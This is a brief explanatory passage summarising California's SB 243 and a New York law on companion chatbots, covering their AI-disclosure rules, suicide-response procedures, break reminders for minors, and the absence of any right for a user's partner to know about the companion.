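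Companion-chatbot laws in force in 2026 address dangers other than harm to relationships. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies to disclose that a companion is an AI if a reasonable person might be misled, to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to give known minors extra protection, including regular reminders to take a break. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires a similar procedure and regular reminders that the companion isn't human. Neither law gives a user's partner any right to know about the companion.
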